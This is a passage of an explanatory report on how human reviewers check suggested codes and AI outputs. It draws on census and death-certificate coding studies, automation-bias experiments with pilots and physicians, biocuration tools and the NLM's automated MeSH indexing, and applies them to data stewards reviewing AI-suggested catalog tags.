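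The industry figure has two limitations. Inexperienced coders had coded most of the forms in this sample, because the office checked all of new coders' work but only a sample of the others' work. The correct codes were also uncertain, since the three skilled coders all agreed on only 86% of the industry codes. When they split two to one, an original coder who had chosen the minority code was still counted as wrong. Lyberg warns that this probably overstates both the error rate and the weakness of verification, but he still considers the results far from the ideal of removing every error.

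Verification cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Lyberg doesn't consider the money wasted, because he thinks people work better when they know that somebody will check their work. He doesn't measure this effect, and a company can't assume that checking software's output would bring the same benefit.

Lyberg also argues that offices often put their best people in the wrong place. Suppose one group of coders gets 20% of codes wrong, another gets 10% wrong, and either group would miss half the errors when verifying. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group verifies, as was usual, the final error rate is

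20% × 50% = 10%.

If they swap places, it is

10% × 50% = 5%.

Planners suggested having the better coders code first and the weaker ones verify for both the 1965 and 1970 censuses, but Lyberg found that managers resisted the idea. The argument for this arrangement also supports letting an AI system go first when it makes fewer errors than the stewards. It assumes that weaker coders verify as well as stronger ones and that verifiers don't replace correct codes with wrong ones.

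### Death certificates in the United States

The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) did similar work on nearly two million death certificates a year. A doctor listed the conditions that led to a death, and a coder gave each condition a number from the International Classification of Diseases. A computer program then usually selected the underlying cause of death from these codes.

In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris summarises studies by the NCHS and the US Census Bureau. In some of these studies, dependent verifiers accepted as many as 70% of the wrong codes they saw, but they almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one.

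Harris and French (1980) examined this more closely in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*. They selected 30 of the 472 batches, called lots, of 1974 death records that coders had processed. For quality control, three coders had already independently coded a 10% sample of each lot. The study used these samples, which totaled 8,973 certificates.

Harris and French then had three more people code each certificate. A dependent verifier, chosen from the better coders, saw the original coder's work. One expert saw the work of the original coder and one other coder, while a second expert saw neither. They used the second expert's codes, adjusted for her own errors, as their best measure of the truth.

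| Method | Estimated error rate of the original coders |
|---|---|
| Expert working independently, taken as the truth | 4.27% |
| Three independent coders, majority rule | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, with an expert settling disagreements | 3.05% |

The lowest estimate came from a method in which an expert settled disagreements between two coders. She would have seen only the 2,055 codes, out of 27,952, on which the coders differed, so she would not have seen any code on which both made the same mistake. Atlan's exception queue for data stewards has the same weakness.

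Before an adjustment, the dependent verifiers estimated the original coders' error rate at 4.24%, almost the same as the independent expert's estimate, largely because two kinds of mistake offset each other. The verifiers found 811 of the coders' 1,180 errors and missed 369 (31%), but they also marked 357 correct codes as wrong (about 1.3% of all correct codes). Harris and French estimated that 156 of the codes the verifiers marked as wrong involved ambiguous conditions for which the original code was also acceptable. Removing these lowered the estimate to 3.67%.

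At these rates, review removes more errors than it introduces only if more than about 1.9% of the codes are wrong, or about 1.1% if the 156 ambiguous cases are excluded. The original coders were wrong more often than that, so the verifiers' changes would have improved the data.

Harris and French doubted that dependent verifiers would do this well in everyday work. Those in the study knew that they were part of a special project and that others would review their decisions, and they had no production targets. In 1973, when the office used dependent verification routinely, almost nobody reviewed the verifiers, and they could earn cash awards for processing more than the average number of records. Agreeing with the original coder was the quickest way to earn a bonus because verifiers had to retype only the records they changed.

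Using dependent verification, the office measured an error rate of 2.5% for the 1973 records. The next year, with almost the same staff and instructions, it measured 3.2% using independent verification. The coders may have become worse, but it is more likely that the 1973 verifiers had missed errors.

Seeing earlier answers seems to have affected even the experts. The same six people filled both expert roles, though never for the same lot. After Harris and French removed errors the experts had wrongly charged, the original coders' estimated error rate was 3.60% when the experts could see other coders' work and 4.27% when they couldn't. The adjustment is inexact and may account for part of the gap. But both figures cover the same certificates, and time pressure or lack of skill can't easily explain the difference.

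### Why a bad batch can pass

The NCHS also had coders verify a sample from each lot of death certificates to decide whether to accept the lot. If they found too many errors, the entire lot was recoded. Errors missed in the sample could therefore leave thousands of other certificates uncorrected.

Harris gives an example with a sample of 90 codes, in which a batch passes if the checker finds at most 7 errors. If 14% of the codes in the batch are wrong, the sample will contain 12.6 errors on average, so the batch should usually fail.

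If the checker has probability p of finding an error in any one code, the binomial formula gives the probability that she finds exactly k errors:

P(k) = C(90, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(90 − k)

Here C(90, k) is the number of ways to choose k codes out of 90. The probability that the batch passes is the sum of P(0) through P(7).

A perfect checker finds every error, so p = 0.14. The three largest terms are P(7) = 0.029, P(6) = 0.015 and P(5) = 0.006, and the other five add up to 0.003. The total is 0.053, so the batch has about a 5% chance of passing.

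If the checker misses half the errors but never marks a correct code as wrong, the chance that she finds an error in any given code is p = 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07. On average she finds 6.3 errors, which is below the limit. The same sum now gives the batch a 0.706 probability of passing, although its quality hasn't changed.

Adding the miss rate from the 1974 death records and the worst one that Harris mentions gives the following results.

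| Miss rate | Errors found on average | Chance that the batch passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.6 | 5% |
| 31% | 8.7 | 35% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 71% |
| 70% | 3.8 | 96% |

Harris notes that a perfect checker and one who misses half the errors reach almost the same decisions when no more than 4% of the codes are wrong. A weak check can therefore seem reliable for years and then fail when the coding gets worse. A data manager who asks a colleague to check 90 approved tags after a change of AI model could have the same problem. If the colleague can see the tags, a low error count may only mean that she missed most of the errors.

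### Independent review and the majority rule

In independent review, coders must not see one another's answers. The most practical way to ensure this was to have them write on separate forms and use a computer to match the results. To save money, the 1970 US and Swedish censuses started with two coders and added a third only when the first two disagreed.

The method works because two coders seldom make the same mistake by chance. If each gets 10% of the codes wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only 1% of the items, and they will choose the same wrong code even less often.

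In practice, two coders' errors are partly related, because the same unclear handwriting or vague instruction can mislead both. Lyberg cites British tests in which a single expert judged that coders who agreed on an occupation code were wrong in 0.7 to 1.8% of cases. In the death-certificate study, the majority code was right about 98% of the time overall, but about 80% of the time when only two of the three coders agreed.

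The majority can also overrule the one coder who read the instructions properly. In an example that Lyberg repeats, a coding manual assigns code 111 to diagnosis X, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if diagnosis Y is also present. Two coders who stop at the first instruction will outvote a colleague who read both, and the system will record the error as hers. Harris and French found that this happened, though less often than some staff feared. The independent expert sided with the outvoted coder alone in 15.7% of cases when two good coders outvoted a third good coder, and in 9.3% when they outvoted a poor coder.

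A company that lets two AI models and a steward vote on each tag would risk the same problem. If both models tag cust_ref from its name alone, they will probably produce the same tag and outvote the steward who opened the customer table.

Some items have no single right answer. Harris and French let their two experts enter more than one acceptable set of codes for a certificate. At least one expert did so for 684 certificates, but both did so for only 114 of them. The experts disagreed about which certificates were ambiguous as well as how to code them.

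Independent review is also slower and more expensive than dependent review, and it takes longer to show that a coder's work is getting worse. Its cost kept Statistics Sweden from using it throughout the 1970 census. But by 1986 it had largely replaced dependent review there, because it found more errors and gave clearer information about them.

In 1982 the NCHS began replacing its three-coder system of independent review with one in which a third coder settled disagreements between two others. Based on the 1974 records, Harris calculated that two coders would agree on about 93% of codes, leaving fewer than 7% for the third. The new system and smaller samples together reduced the staff time spent checking three medical coding operations by 75%.

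Checking fewer codes made bad batches harder to detect. Under the original plan for death certificates, coders checked 900 codes from each batch and passed the batch if they found no more than 45 errors. Under the new plan, they checked 90 codes and allowed up to 7 errors. This raised the chance of passing a batch with a 10% error rate from almost zero to 30%. Harris considered this acceptable because the coding had been good for years, with average error rates of about 3%.

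By then, the NCHS used independent review for virtually all its coding. But Harris thought dependent review worked better for items that need little judgment, such as sex, age and place of birth, than for medical conditions. A checker can compare these simple entries with the form at a glance, so the proposed code is unlikely to influence her much. The Swedish results fit this view, since verifiers removed a larger share of the errors in one-digit relationship codes than in three-digit industry codes.

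A data catalog could divide its work in the same way. A steward can probably confirm the AI's draft description of a "created_at" column safely. For cust_ref, she would do better to check the linked tables and choose a tag before seeing the AI's choice. If doing this for every column would take too long, she could do it for a random sample. A 10% sample of the 130,000 columns in the earlier example would take 433 hours at two minutes per column. It would show how often the AI's tags were wrong but correct only the sampled columns.

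### Testing coders with known answers

Statisticians also tested coders with master sets, collections of items whose correct codes are known. Lyberg describes several uses for them. A supervisor can check whether new coders are ready for real work or need more training, and whether an experienced coder's work is getting worse. If many good coders fail on the same items, the categories themselves may be badly defined.

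Building a master set requires establishing the right answers first, which is hard when even experts disagree. Suitable items are also hard to find. Lyberg considered it most practical to take them from an earlier survey, but such a set cannot monitor current production directly and has to run alongside it as a separate test. Statistics Sweden built a master set for the 1970 census to catch problems early, but it proved most useful for teaching. Coders practised on it for two weeks before they started work.

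A company could build a master set of columns whose meaning its staff have established by tracing the data to its source. Having stewards tag these columns without help would test how well they understand the data. But a steward who tags cust_ref correctly on her own may still accept a wrong tag when the AI suggests it. Measuring that requires planting wrong tags among the AI's suggestions.

Tests like these can also show when the coding system causes more errors than the coders do. In a study of the Swedish labour force survey, researchers could attribute only about 24% of the industry coding errors entirely to the coder. Most came from the list of categories or the aids for applying it. For the 1975 census, Statistics Sweden merged some occupations that people's answers didn't clearly separate, such as chemists and physicists, and let coders use "not specified" categories more often. The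 error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% in 1970 to almost 8%. The 1975 census also had fewer variables to code, so these changes may not explain all the improvement. A company whose stewards keep disagreeing about "personal data" tags may likewise gain more from a clearer definition than from a second reviewer.

Software has since taken over much of this coding. In its 1978 survey of household spending, Statistics Sweden used a dictionary of known descriptions to code purchases. The program coded 65% of them with an error rate below 1%, and people coded the rest. Since June 2022, the NCHS, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has used MedCoder, a system that includes a machine-learning model trained on past death records. According to *MedCoder*, a description of the system by the US health department (HHS), the software automatically rejects complex or frequently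 miscoded causes of death, and people then code or review them. HHS reports that over 85% of deaths are coded automatically, up from 70–75% under the previous system.

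## Pilots and doctors who were given wrong advice

The verifiers in the census and death-certificate studies checked other people's work. Research on people who get wrong advice from a machine began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring that pilots once did. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, introduced the term automation bias and measured it in simulated flights.

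These experiments are old. The automated aid was a program that displayed short instructions, and many of the people flying were students. But the experiments distinguished acting on a wrong prompt from missing something the machine didn't flag, and both errors also occur in data catalogs.

### Simulated flights in the 1990s

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol of the plane. At the same time, they had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

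Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could catch any mistake by glancing at them.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
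| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The 65% is a miss rate in the sense used for stewards, meaning the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

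The aid still improved the overall score. It added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and cost about 6 on the other 12. That is a gain of 0.127 per event when the aid was right and a loss of 0.516 when it failed. If w is the share of events on which the aid fails, the gain and loss cancel out when

0.127 × (1 − w) = 0.516 × w,

which gives a w of about 20%. The aid in the experiment failed on 12%. The calculation assumes that people would be no more careful with a worse aid.

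The students followed the aid even though they underestimated how many events it announced. It announced 94% of them, but the students' average guess was 81%. They found the session just as hard as the other group did, and their joystick control was no better, so any attention they saved by not watching the gauges didn't visibly improve their flying.

### Prompts, partners and training

Skitka's second experiment tested some obvious remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

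Each crew also received one of three kinds of training. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told to check, and was taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

On average, the crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a measurable difference to either number. Crews who were told they must check followed 3.31 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could, a difference too small to rule out chance. Explaining the errors to crews reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59 (43%), but had no effect on missed events.

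A catalog that labels its drafts "AI-generated, please verify" relies on a prompt much like Skitka's. It is less clear whether adding a second approver would help. The co-pilots had arithmetic to do, so a second steward with no other work might catch more errors than they did, though few companies have such a person.

Managers might also try holding reviewers accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only when they reanalyzed the data. It may mean that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

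When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" seeing expected evidence that wasn't there. A steward could make the same sincere mistake if an auditor asked her what she had checked a month earlier.

### Attention and workload

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained much of it by how people divide their attention. Checking a machine competes for attention with a person's other tasks. When the machine is almost always right, checks seldom find an error, so people turn their attention to those other tasks. The problem is worst when they have several things to do at once. Experts and beginners are both prone to it, and practice alone doesn't cure it.

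A steward may accept a wrong suggestion in several ways. She may never open the customer table that cust_ref links to. She may open it, see that every customer is a company, and decide that the AI must know something she doesn't. Or she may look at the table while distracted and take nothing in. A log of the pages she opened would show only the first of these.

The attention account of automation bias comes from cockpits and control rooms, where people handle many tasks at once. But Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, point out that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because some advice is hard to verify. Advice is often hard to verify in medicine, where a doctor may have no instrument reading to check it against.

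### Estimating the share of tumour cells

The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to an article in BMJ Future Health (2026). Rosbach and colleagues tested how well pathology experts do this on a routine task, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

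The 28 participants, most with over 15 years of experience, first judged 20 images without AI. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. All the AI's estimates, including the wrong ones, came from a working model. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

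The experts' average error fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that line. Of those switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one.

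The study reports a 7% rate of automation bias, which is those 38 cases out of all 560 estimates. Because the 560 include the estimates for which the AI was right, a manager who took 7% to be the share of wrong advice that experts let through would be far too optimistic. In mammogram studies cited in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020), experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

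The average error fell even though the switches did slightly more harm than good at the 25% line. The difference between 38 and 29 is small and could be due to chance. Some experts might also have crossed the line on a second viewing without any AI, since these estimates are known to vary a lot.

Most of the AI's influence was less visible than a switch. To measure it, the researchers scored how far each expert had moved from her own earlier estimate towards the AI's:

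reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

A score of 0 means that she ignored the AI, and 1 means that she adopted its number. The steward from the earlier example would have kept cust_ref for two years, saw the AI propose seven, and settled on five, which gives her a score of 3 / (2 + 3) = 0.6. The experts averaged 0.51. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as good as you are, so the average alone doesn't show a mistake.

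It is more worrying that the experts also moved towards bad advice. For cases in which the AI was further from the truth than the expert's own first estimate, the study's statistical model gives

final = 2.2 + 0.64 × own + 0.30 × AI.

Suppose the true share is 20%, the expert's first estimate is 20%, and the AI suggests 50%. Under the model, her predicted final answer is 2.2 + 12.8 + 15 = 30%. She has rejected most of the AI's advice, but her answer is still above the 25% line when the true share is below it.

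When the AI was closer to the truth, its weight rose to 0.74, against 0.26 for the expert's own estimate, so the experts could tell good advice from bad to some extent. These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. An expert whose first estimate was far off would probably have come closer to the truth on a second try even without AI, and nobody repeated the task without it to measure that improvement.

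Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown, but 19 correct judgments were overturned both with and without it. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, though with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could be chance.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts relied on it more when they were more confident in their AI-aided answers, and on average they were more confident with the AI than without it. A reviewer who feels confident in an approval may feel that way because of the AI's suggestion.

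### Heart sounds and a failing AI

The pathology AI's performance stayed the same throughout the study. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI that people have reason to trust starts to malfunction.

The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited the recommendations to become less accurate with every block of ten recordings. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

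| Block | Wrong recommendations out of 10 | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% |
| 2 | 4 | Above the AI's 60%, below physicians working alone |
| 3 | 5 | Above the AI's 50%, below physicians working alone |
| 4 | 10 | 58%, below physicians working alone |

The comparison with physicians working alone comes from half the participants, who classified each sound before they saw the recommendation. Their unaided accuracy didn't fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

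Every recommendation in the fourth block was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so a physician who answered wrongly ended up agreeing with the AI. This happened in 42% of answers. The physicians' accuracy was therefore 58%, only eight points higher than tossing a coin would have given.

The first block shows the opposite problem, with physicians rejecting good advice. Nine of the ten recommendations were right, so a physician who accepted them all would have scored 90%, but the group scored 81%. The physicians must have rejected about 10% of the right recommendations if they always accepted the wrong one, and about 21% if they always caught it. Review does net damage when, as here, the suggestions are good and the reviewer rejects too many of them.

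After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) also reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

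Some physicians seem to have doubted themselves instead. Among those who answered before seeing the recommendation, confidence in that first answer fell as the AI got worse, though the answers stayed about as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to question their own judgment when they disagreed with the AI.

The study has limits. More than a third of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience made no difference to the results. Participants had no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The accuracy of real systems rarely falls from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a slower or patchier decline might be harder to notice. The mismatched pictures make it impossible to say how much of the drop in the last block the wrong recommendations caused.

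Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards for successful oversight. People working with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. The physicians failed the first standard in block 1 and the second in the other three blocks. To apply these standards to a data catalog, a company needs to know how accurate the AI's tags are before review and how accurate stewards are without the AI.

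### Committing to an answer first

The physicians who answered before seeing the recommendation were testing a remedy called cognitive forcing. It is meant to make people think a case through before the advice can influence them, usually by asking them to commit to a view first. It resembles independent review, except that the same person can then change their answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance on AI compared with showing people explanations for its recommendations. However, there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they liked and trusted it. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

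In the heart-sound study, making physicians commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation didn't help. In the last block, those who committed first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This is weak evidence that committing first does harm, because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. But the results show no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted.

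Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with explanations, which can themselves increase trust in an AI, as Rosbach and colleagues note. Schlicker and colleagues compared forcing with seeing the bare recommendation first, which may be harder to beat.

The difference between the tasks may matter more. Committing to an answer first helps a person notice that she disagrees with the AI, but she then has to decide who is right. A physician could replay the recording she had already heard and weigh her own impression against a machine she believed was 96% accurate. If she then defers to the machine, forming her own view first hasn't helped. A steward who disagrees with the tag on cust_ref can find out who is right by opening the customer table, so committing first is more likely to help her, provided she has time to look.

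The heart-sound results also suggest keeping the first answer. From the second block onwards, the physicians' unaided answers were better than the final answers they gave after a chance to revise. When the US death-certificate coders disagreed, a third coder decided, so the original coders could not replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

Stored first answers can also reveal a failing AI even if no reviewer notices the change. Let h be the share of cases that a person gets right alone and a the share that the AI gets right. With two possible answers and unrelated errors, they disagree on a share of cases equal to

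h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a.

A hypothetical person who is right 75% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 30% of cases, with a 60% accurate AI in 45%, and with an AI that is always wrong in 75%. Someone tracking the disagreement rate would see the problem without having to judge any heart sounds. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many cases, may be better placed to detect malfunctions than a physician under time pressure.

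### Stewards with long queues

Automation bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the exact rates from cockpits and clinics don't transfer to data catalogs. However, the 60% miss rate assumed earlier for a hypothetical steward is between the 42% in the last heart-sound block and the 65% in Skitka's first experiment.

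The omission result probably applies best to data governance. Students missed unannounced events even though the gauges were in plain view and watching them was part of the task. A catalog that shows only the columns with suggestions gives a steward less chance of noticing an omission than those students had.

Reminders would probably have little effect on data stewards too, because clicking past a "please verify" label takes no more effort than ignoring Skitka's prompt. Training stewards on examples of wrong tags that earlier reviewers accepted is more likely to help. Skitka's results suggest that this training would reduce commission errors without eliminating them, but would not help with columns that the AI left untagged.

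No passenger or patient depended on the answers in these experiments, so the pilots and doctors may not have taken more care than someone approving column descriptions would. This makes the experiments weaker evidence about real hospitals and, if anything, better evidence about low-stakes work. A steward may feel even less accountable than the participants did, since a wrong tag may not cause trouble for years and few people will trace it back to her.

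Errors are also likely to be rarer in a good catalog than in these experiments. Half the recommendations in the heart-sound study were wrong, and so were six of the aid's 94 instructions in Skitka's first experiment. If only 1% of suggestions are wrong, a steward can accept hundreds of correct ones in a row, and if the attention account is right, she will check less and less. None of the experiments ran long enough to measure this. Skitka's flights lasted a little over an hour in total, while the queue of 26,000 suggestions in the earlier example would take 867 hours. The experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI-suggested labels, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites, used a task closer to a steward's.

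The findings on time pressure are harder to apply to data stewards, because the pathologists had a countdown on each image. A steward usually has a weekly target and can decide which items to hurry, provided the screen helps her tell easy items from hard ones.

Stewards have one advantage over the physicians because they can often look up the answer. They can't look up judgment calls, such as how long to keep a table, and experts may also defer to an AI on those. For these decisions, the software could store the number a steward enters before she sees the AI's, so that the record shows how much the suggestion changed her answer.

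## Curating and indexing the biomedical literature

Biologists publish far more papers than any of them can read, so they rely on databases that record, for example, which enzyme acts on which chemical. Specialists called biocurators fill these databases by reading papers and marking the genes, the chemicals and the relations between them. They also link each mark to a standard identifier, so that a search for vitamin C finds papers that call it ascorbic acid. Text-mining software often proposes the marks, and the curator then removes, changes or adds to them.

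Curating biomedical literature is closer to a data steward's work than flying or diagnosis is. Curators label long runs of text at a desk and can often settle a doubt by reading further.

### Three curators and 60 abstracts

Rak, Batista-Navarro and colleagues (2014), in *Text-mining-assisted biocuration workflows in Argo*, tested their software, Argo, on 60 abstracts about metabolism. Curators marked half the abstracts from scratch and corrected Argo's existing marks in the other half. Four curators joined, but one dropped out early. The other three marked chemicals, and one also marked genes and "trigger" words that signal a reaction, such as "hydroxylation".

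Rak and colleagues then compared Argo's marks with each curator's final marks, using three standard measures. Precision is the share of the software's marks that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct marks that the software found. The F-score combines the two and lies closer to the lower one:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here a mark counted as correct if the curator had made or kept the same one. For Curator 2's chemicals on unmarked text, Argo's precision was 39% and its recall 60%, so

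F = 2 × 0.39 × 0.60 / (0.39 + 0.60) = 0.47.

On text that Argo had already marked, its precision against the same curator was 93% and its recall 97%, for an F-score of 95%. The table gives the F-scores for chemicals. Its last two columns compare the marks with the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), whose own curators had already recorded the interacting chemicals and genes in each abstract.

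| | Agreement with Argo, unmarked text | Agreement with Argo, pre-marked text | Match with CTD, unmarked text | Match with CTD, pre-marked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curator 1 | 55% | 57% | 44% | 43% |
| Curator 2 | 47% | 95% | 43% | 27% |
| Curator 3 | 50% | 95% | 46% | 25% |
| Argo alone | – | – | 25% | 24% |

Curators 2 and 3 could have agreed with Argo more on the pre-marked text for good reasons. Argo might have done better on those abstracts, or its marks might have helped the curators find chemicals they would otherwise have overlooked.

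Curator 1's agreement with Argo hardly changed in the second half, which suggests that Argo did not do much better there. For Curators 2 and 3, recall against CTD fell from 67% and 66% to 53% and 49%, and F-scores fell almost to Argo's own. The marks therefore do not seem to have helped them find chemicals they would have overlooked. All the CTD scores are low, partly because CTD lists only chemicals that take part in an interaction and the researchers had to match names approximately, but those problems affect both halves of the experiment.

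Agreement between the curators changed in the same way. On unmarked text, every pair agreed with an F-score of 76% to 82%. On pre-marked text, Curators 2 and 3 agreed with each other at 92%, but with Curator 1 at only 56% to 57%. Rak and colleagues conclude that the suggestions tended to influence curators' decisions. The two curators whose annotations moved furthest towards Argo's were specialists from a chemical database.

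Argo's suggestions may have influenced Curator 1 too. This curator's agreement with Argo on trigger words rose from 69% on unmarked text to 93% on pre-marked text. The share of the curator's trigger words that Argo had also found rose from 55% to 88%, most likely because the curator added fewer of the words Argo had missed.

### Faster work in small trials

Developers of these tools mostly promote them as a way to save time. In *Egas*, Campos, Lourenço and colleagues (2014) gave four curators 50 abstracts each and showed them suggestions for half. Three of the four worked 1.5 to 4 times faster with the suggestions. But the researchers also saw curators accept suggestions, or change them only slightly, "without thorough analysis and reflection". They warn that the software's conventions can get into the data this way. For example, the software might treat a species name as part of a protein's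 name when the project's guidelines don't.

In *tagtog*, Cejuela, McQuilton and colleagues (2014) timed two curators, who each marked gene names in 20 documents by hand and then corrected the software's marks in 20 others. One took 6 hours 34 minutes by hand and 4 hours 5 minutes with the software's marks, making her or him 1.6 times as fast. The other went from 9 hours 19 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, or 1.9 times as fast. Both did the manual set first, so they may have sped up partly because they had got used to the tool. Cejuela and colleagues planned to investigate this.

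The evidence on whether Argo saved time was inconclusive. Only two curators reported their times, and with suggestions one took a third less time and the other a fifth more. *Mining clinical attributes of genomic variants through assisted literature curation in Egas* (Matos, Campos and colleagues, 2016) reports a later trial in which five curators spent 11% less time per abstract with Egas's suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance.

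Curators in that trial also agreed with one another significantly more on pre-marked text. Matos and colleagues present this as a gain in consistency, and it may be one, since suggestions can remind everyone to mark the same things. But Argo's Curators 2 and 3 also became more consistent with each other, apparently by following the same software, so agreement between reviewers who have seen the same suggestions is weak evidence that they are right.

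Each comparison had two to five curators, so these trials can't reliably estimate time saved or bias. None of them included planted errors to measure how many wrong suggestions curators accept. The software is also old, and a better tool would make fewer wrong marks for curators to miss.

How much a curator can add depends on how often the software's first choice is right. *Assisted neuroscience knowledge extraction via machine learning applied to neural reconstruction metadata* (Bijari, Zoubi and Ascoli, 2022) describes a tool that gives curators of a database of nerve-cell shapes a ranked list of terms. The right term was on the list about 84% of the time but came first only about 62% of the time, so a curator who always took the top suggestion would be wrong in more than a third of cases. Bijari and colleagues estimate that the tool saves at least half the labour, but a curator still has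 to read the list.

### Suggested headings at the National Library of Medicine

The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) used suggest-then-confirm for two decades and then stopped requiring it. NLM runs MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles searchable through the PubMed website. Each article gets subject headings from a fixed list of more than 27,000, called MeSH, so that a search for "Hip Fractures" can find articles that word the idea differently.

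Indexers used to choose the headings after reviewing the full article. In 2002 the NLM began offering them suggestions from its own software, the Medical Text Indexer. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) reports that indexers consulted the suggestions for 16% of articles in 2002 and 62% in 2014. Contract indexers were paid by the article, so Mork and colleagues reason that they would have ignored a tool that didn't help. The increase is good evidence that the suggestions saved time, but weaker evidence of accuracy, because the same pay also rewards an indexer for accepting a plausible heading without checking it.

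In 2011 the library began using the software to assign the first set of headings for 14 journals on which it performed well. An indexer then removed wrong headings and added missing ones. By 2014 this arrangement covered 230 journals.

These indexers seem to have done more than approve suggestions without checking them. The software's headings matched the human indexing of those journals with an F-score of 70%, far below the 95% for two of Argo's curators. One likely reason is that indexers could read the whole article, while the software used only the title and abstract. Every indexed article needs headings for details such as the age, sex and species of the research subjects, and those details often appear only in the full text.

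Even so, the software had come close to one human benchmark. In a 1983 study of 760 articles, two indexers agreed on 55% of all the headings that either chose. By the same measure, the software and the indexer agreed on 54% for the software-first journals in 2014. The comparison favors the software, because the library had picked journals that suited it and the indexers started from the headings it suggested.

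### Full automation in 2022

The indexers could not keep up with the number of new articles. The National Library of Medicine (NLM) had 127 indexers and revisers for more than 800,000 articles a year, according to the NLM report *A Report to the Board of Scientific Counselors*. That works out to about 25 articles per person per working day. By early 2021 the backlog had reached about 600,000 articles, staff said in *NLM Office Hours* (2022). Articles indexed entirely by people waited an average of 145 days in the 2021 fiscal year, according to NLM.

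In December 2021 the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) announced that software would index every article, and by April 2022 the software was indexing all MEDLINE journals. Indexing now usually takes about a day.

People still check some of the results. At first they scanned every record the software indexed on its own, but the library later limited this to selected groups, such as articles about genes and proteins. In 2022 its curators, all former indexers, also reviewed a random 10% of each day's records. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MTIX* (2024), people will also curate roughly a third of automatically indexed articles.

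MTIX, a neural network, took over the indexing in April 2024. When the library compared MTIX and its predecessor with human indexing on about 40,000 articles, MTIX had an F-score of 74% and its predecessor 58%. MTIX was trained on millions of articles published between 2007 and 2022, including past decisions by the indexers it replaced.

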